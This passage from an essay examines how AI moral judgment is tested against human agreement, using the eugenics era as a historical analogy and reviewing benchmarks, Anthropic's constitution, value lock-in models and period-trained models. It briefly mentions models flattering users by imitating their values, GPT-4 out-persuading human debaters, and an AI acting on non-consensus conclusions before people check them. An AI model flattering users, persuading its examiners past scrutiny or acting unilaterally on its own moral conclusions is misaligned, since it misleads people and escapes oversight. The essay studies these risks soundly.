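| Why an excuse succeeds or fails (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

People agreed with each other barely more than they agreed with the models, so the low figures in the last column are weaker evidence of a difference between people and machines than they look. The pattern of the choices is better evidence. When judging excuses for not doing a duty, people most often called the excuse irrelevant (37.9% of choices), while the leading models most often called it morally wrong (57.0%). In one case, a driver said he didn't have to pay at a toll booth because he had stolen the car. All the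 annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators said the theft had nothing to do with the toll, while every model objected to the theft.

Sometimes the verdicts differed too, and it isn't obvious that the models were wrong. The annotators all thought that a man who had sold a customer a nice truck deserved the customer's recommendation. The three leading models judged that he didn't. Plenty of people would agree with the models, but the answer key counts this as an error.

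*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) tries to score the reasoning itself by breaking a moral judgment into steps. The model has to list the actions open to a person, predict their consequences, work out what a general value such as loyalty requires in this situation, and check the consequences against that requirement. The openly available models tested varied a great deal and were weakest at abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible explanation of the facts. Scoring the steps separately is useful because a judge can fail at one and pass the others. Many supporters of sterilization went wrong at the second step, when they predicted what would happen if Carrie Buck had more children.

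Models seem good at noticing that a moral question is present. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) had models label the moral values expressed in more than 100,000 social media posts and news extracts, which nearly 700 people had also labelled. By their estimate, the models missed a value that was there 19.4% of the time, compared with 52.7% for people, but saw a value that was not there 16.1% of the time, compared with 10.1%. The study tested whether models detect moral values, not whether they judge moral questions well. A eugenicist could easily have passed such a test, since eugenicists knew that sterilization raised a moral question.

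### What developers tell a model about unpopular conclusions

Developers also write guidelines for how a model should behave when its moral reasoning reaches an unusual conclusion. Anthropic calls its guidelines for Claude a constitution. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the 2023 version was a collection of short rules drawn from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, so Anthropic could defend its choice of sources without defending each norm. In the current version, Anthropic prefers broad values and good judgement to rigid rules.

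A model that uses its own judgement may reach conclusions that most people reject. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses this by distinguishing inquiry from action. Claude may reach novel and controversial views when it discusses ethics. When it acts, it should keep a very strong default toward conventional behaviour and respect basic norms that most people share, such as those against murder, lying, torture and exploitation. Claude should treat serious conflict between its conclusions and those norms as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems.

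This amounts to an agreement test that the model applies to itself, using a short list of settled cases. It probably penalizes foresight less than a test with many items would. Condorcet wanted votes for women and an end to slavery, and neither cause required him to kill, torture or exploit anyone. Compulsory sterilization is much harder to reconcile with a norm against abusing people. But the rule would also have held back some foresighted people, since anyone who hid a runaway slave in 1850 had to be willing to lie about it.

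The rule also depends on the reasoner noticing the conflict. A doctor in 1912 who thought hereditary decline was a grave danger to others would have seen no conflict between his argument and a basic norm, and so no reason to doubt the argument.

Staying close to what people already think has a further cost if they ought to change their minds. Three Google DeepMind researchers, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Everyone in it has a personal AI assistant, which keeps an estimate *M* of the person's values *V*. At each step the assistant updates its estimate, and also pulls the person back towards it:

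new *M* = (1 − *λ*)*M* + *λV*

change in *V* caused by the assistant = *α*(*M* − *V*)

Here *λ* is how fast the assistant learns and *α* is how strongly it influences the person. People also learn from experience, so at each step they move some fraction of the way towards the values that suit their circumstances.

If a change in circumstances moves the values that suit them from 0 to 1, and people cover a tenth of the remaining distance at each step, a person without an assistant gets halfway in 7 steps. It takes 55 steps with an influential assistant that learns slowly (*α* = 0.4, *λ* = 0.05), and 12 with one that is just as influential but learns quickly (*λ* = 0.5). This example leaves out the influence of neighbours, which the full model includes.

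Tomašev and his co-authors call the danger value lock-in, and recommend assistants that adapt. But the model doesn't specify which values are morally right, and delaying a change in values isn't always harmful. Slow-learning assistants would have slowed the spread of support for sterilization in the 1920s, but also its rejection in the 1950s.

*ProgressGym*, a set of research tools from 2024, is meant to avoid lock-in by training models to imitate the way human morality has progressed, so that they don't inherit present-day blind spots. This assumes that the changes in the training data were progress. A model trained in 1930 on the previous forty years of educated opinion might well have recommended more sterilization.

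### Models that know nothing after 1913 or 1930

Researchers can now test how far a model takes on the morality of its sources, because several groups have trained language models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on English writing published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it books from Harvard's library. A larger model, Talkie, was trained on text up to 1930. The Ranke-4B models have several cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces similar models for Polish.

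In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared Talkie's moral views with those of GPT-5.5. They took 12 questions from old opinion surveys, on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty and whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence and had both models complete it with a verdict and a reason. They sampled each model 25 times per sentence and chose one answer to represent that model, preferring answers on the side it usually took.

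The two models gave opposing answers on 10 of the 12. For example, Talkie answered that interracial marriages are unsuccessful because racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". An agreement test that used either model's answers as the key would give the other model a score of 2 out of 12.

The researchers deliberately chose contested questions, so the models would probably differ less on theft or cruelty. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers before the researchers required it to choose. Talkie's answers are also an imperfect measure of what people thought in 1930. They matched the majority on five of the eight questions taken from early Gallup polls, and those polls date from 1936 or later.

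None of the 12 questions was about eugenics, and nobody appears to have published a test of any such model on the subject. The nearest evidence is Talkie's answer about interracial marriage and a study of word associations. *TimeCapsule* (2026) found that a nineteenth-century model associated "progress" with "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while a modern model associated it with "improvement" and "invention". Word associations are much weaker evidence than verdicts.

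Researchers could easily test models' views on eugenics by giving each model in the Ranke-4B family the unfinished sentence "For the state to sterilize feeble-minded people is" and seeing how the answers change between the 1913 and 1946 cut-offs. They could then add a fact, such as Punnett's calculation that sterilization would take thousands of years to work, and see whether the answers change. *Introducing talkie* describes a modern twin of talkie that has the same design but was trained on recent web pages. Comparing the two would help separate the effect of old text from the effect of being a small model.

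It would be interesting to test whether a model trained on everything published by 1927 correctly judged that the critics of Goddard and Laughlin had the better evidence. If it did, training on a wide range of texts could protect an AI from errors that most legislators made. If it repeated what most of the books and journals said, its judgment would be conventional despite the breadth of its training.

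The answers would need careful interpretation. Most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the nineteenth century, before any state had a sterilization law, so its answers on the subject might mean little. Some later knowledge also leaks in. Luo and her co-authors note that Talkie can name the American president of 1936. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that a model of a period's texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. The patients whom eugenicists wanted to sterilize published very little, so their views would be underrepresented.

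### Why AI dissenters might repeat human mistakes

The period-limited models suggest that a language model's morality comes largely from its training text. Current models have been trained on the condemnations of eugenics as well as the arguments for it, which gives them an advantage over anyone in 1912. But this advantage is limited to questions that people have already debated thoroughly. If educated writers today are mostly wrong about a question, most of the text a model has been trained on about it will be wrong too.

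An AI's dissent may also follow a fashion among educated people. *token and taboo*, a LessWrong post, asked five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, ten times each, to name present-day moral taboos that might deserve questioning. The models often succeeded, even though they were trained to be harmless by current standards, and the author suspected that some would do better than the average person.

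A commenter pointed out that all of the published examples were already familiar to LessWrong readers and futurists. This may be partly because the post left out answers likely to start arguments. Still, it suggests that the models were repeating the dissent of one educated circle rather than finding errors that nobody had noticed. Current models also tend to imitate their users' values, the author warned, and a model that questions taboos only when asked offers little independent dissent.

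False factual beliefs could mislead an AI for the same reason they misled legislators. A model trained on the medical journals of 1912 would have had good reason to report a consensus in favour of sterilization. An AI can check a claim against far more sources than a person can, but this doesn't help much if the sources copied from each other.

Fluent reasoning makes matters worse. FASPE, an organization that teaches professional ethics through the history of the Nazi period, likens people who use chatbots to reason about ethics to the professionals who rebuilt their ethical frameworks to justify forced sterilization. The comparison is harsh, since most people consult chatbots about things like a quarrel at work. But both cases involve skill at constructing moral justifications, and a language model can produce arguments for almost any side in seconds.

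### Why the human ratio may be the wrong starting point

AI judges lack one common source of human error, self-interest. Irving Fisher belonged to the educated class that he thought should dominate the ignorant, and Pratt had a school to run. A language model has no career to protect, no relatives whose class it might want to see multiply, and nothing to gain from a sterilization law.

However, training can introduce something similar. Developers who reward a model for answers people like create much the same incentive that Fitoussi sees among intellectuals, who depend on their colleagues' approval. A company that sells an AI also may not want it to condemn something its customers do every day. These pressures would tend to produce too little dissent, or dissent that flatters the user, rather than the confident crusading of Owens-Adair.

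Some researchers think models have an advantage because they know more. The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff told Scientific American that models reason about morality far better than the average person, since a person can read only so many books and have only so many social experiences. More knowledge would have helped legislators judge eugenics, because few of them read the good objections that Lippmann, Gilman and others had published. It would have helped less with people like Davenport, who apparently knew the limits of the evidence and ignored them.

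AIs can also make mistakes that no human reformer would make. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested several AI systems for contradictory answers. A chess program that plays far better than any person sometimes gave very different assessments of the same position when they rotated the board, even though rotation makes no difference in positions of that type. An older language model, GPT-3.5, sometimes became more willing to grant a suspect bail when they added crimes to the suspect's record. A prejudiced human judge might be too harsh or too lenient, but would hardly make that mistake. Newer models are much more capable, but the chess program shows that even a very strong system can make strange mistakes.

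AIs are less independent than human judges. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, pairs of leading models from three rival companies gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time on average, and the models agreed on reasons more than people did. If models from all three companies disagree with a human panel, that may be little more evidence against the panel than if one model does. The reformers of 1913 had critics among their peers, such as C. E. S. Wood in Portland. An AI consulted by millions of people might have no such critic, so its error could spread much further than one reformer's.

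Some of these differences would raise the ratio of foresighted judges to mistaken dissenters for AI, and others would lower it. Nobody knows by how much, so the ratio might be higher or lower than it is for humans, and the human ratio is also unknown. Using a guess about human reformers in the formula for the foresighted share of rejected candidates would therefore combine uncertainty about the human ratio with uncertainty about how AI differs from it.

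Testers can do better by examining an AI's own disagreements. The leading models each disagreed with the Ljubljana majority on about 55 of the 500 cases. If the majority was wrong on 1% of the cases (5), at most 5 of a model's 55 disagreements (9%) could be foresighted. If it was wrong on 8% (40), as many as 40 of them (73%) could be. Testers might narrow that range by reading the 55 cases, but they can't narrow it much by studying the abolitionists and the eugenicists.

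### What a disagreement should trigger

Testers could treat each disagreement as a reason to look at the case again, not just as evidence against the judge. The apartment building's residents might have told Daniel and Helen apart by asking for their reasons, since Helen would have had to explain why a landlord may open his tenants' letters.

In their study of moral detection, Skorski and Landowska selected posts in which a model had detected much more moral content than the human annotators, and asked an independent expert to decide who was right. The expert sided with the model in most of them. This was one person's view of selected cases, so it doesn't show that models are usually right when they disagree with people. But a score based only on agreement with the annotators would have counted all of these disagreements against the model.

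An examination of an AI judge could begin by checking whether its verdicts are stable. Testers can give it the same case many times in different words and reverse details that shouldn't matter, which they could never have done with Justice Holmes. Fluri and his co-authors point out that a contradiction proves at least one of the answers is wrong, even when nobody knows which. Passing the test proves much less, because a eugenicist who wanted to sterilize everyone with a certain diagnosis, rich or poor, would also have been consistent.

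People can also check the facts behind the verdict without settling any moral question. A doctor who doubted sterilization in 1913 could have pointed to David Heron's criticisms of the American family trees. Other doctors might have ignored these criticisms, but they would have had specific claims to check.

The moral reasons are the hardest to examine, because the examiners may overlook the same things as the panel. A committee of eugenicists would have found a defence of Carrie Buck's rights sentimental. The examination is more useful if the examiners hold very different moral views and include people who would be affected by the verdict.

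Examination also has a weakness that scoring lacks, because a persuasive judge can win over the examiners. Tomašev et al. cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4% of the time. Bernard Mallet wanted a eugenics pamphlet that doctors would find difficult to understand, and an AI could write something equally difficult without intending to mislead anyone. Examiners can protect themselves by checking the facts against independent sources and asking another AI to argue the opposite case, though an AI with similar training may have the same blind spot.

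How much this matters depends on what people use the AI judge for. Galatolo and his co-authors distinguish AIs that make moral decisions in people's place from AIs that help people think through a decision. When an AI is only helping, an unusual view can be useful even if it is mistaken, because the person still decides. An AI that decides in a person's place might act on a view that departs from consensus before anyone has examined its reasons.

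Testers can therefore treat an AI's arguments and its actions differently. If an AI concludes that a practice nearly everyone accepts is wrong, people can take their time reading its argument. But it should not act on a conclusion that someone should lose a child, a liberty or the ability to have children until people have checked the case. This rule should also apply when the AI's conclusion is conventional, because it was conventional in 1927 to conclude that Virginia could sterilize Carrie Buck.

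Nobody can examine every disagreement of an AI that answers millions of questions a day. Examiners would have to start with the disagreements where a mistake would do the most harm or be impossible to undo, then take a random sample of the rest. The sample would also let them estimate how often that particular AI's dissent is foresighted.
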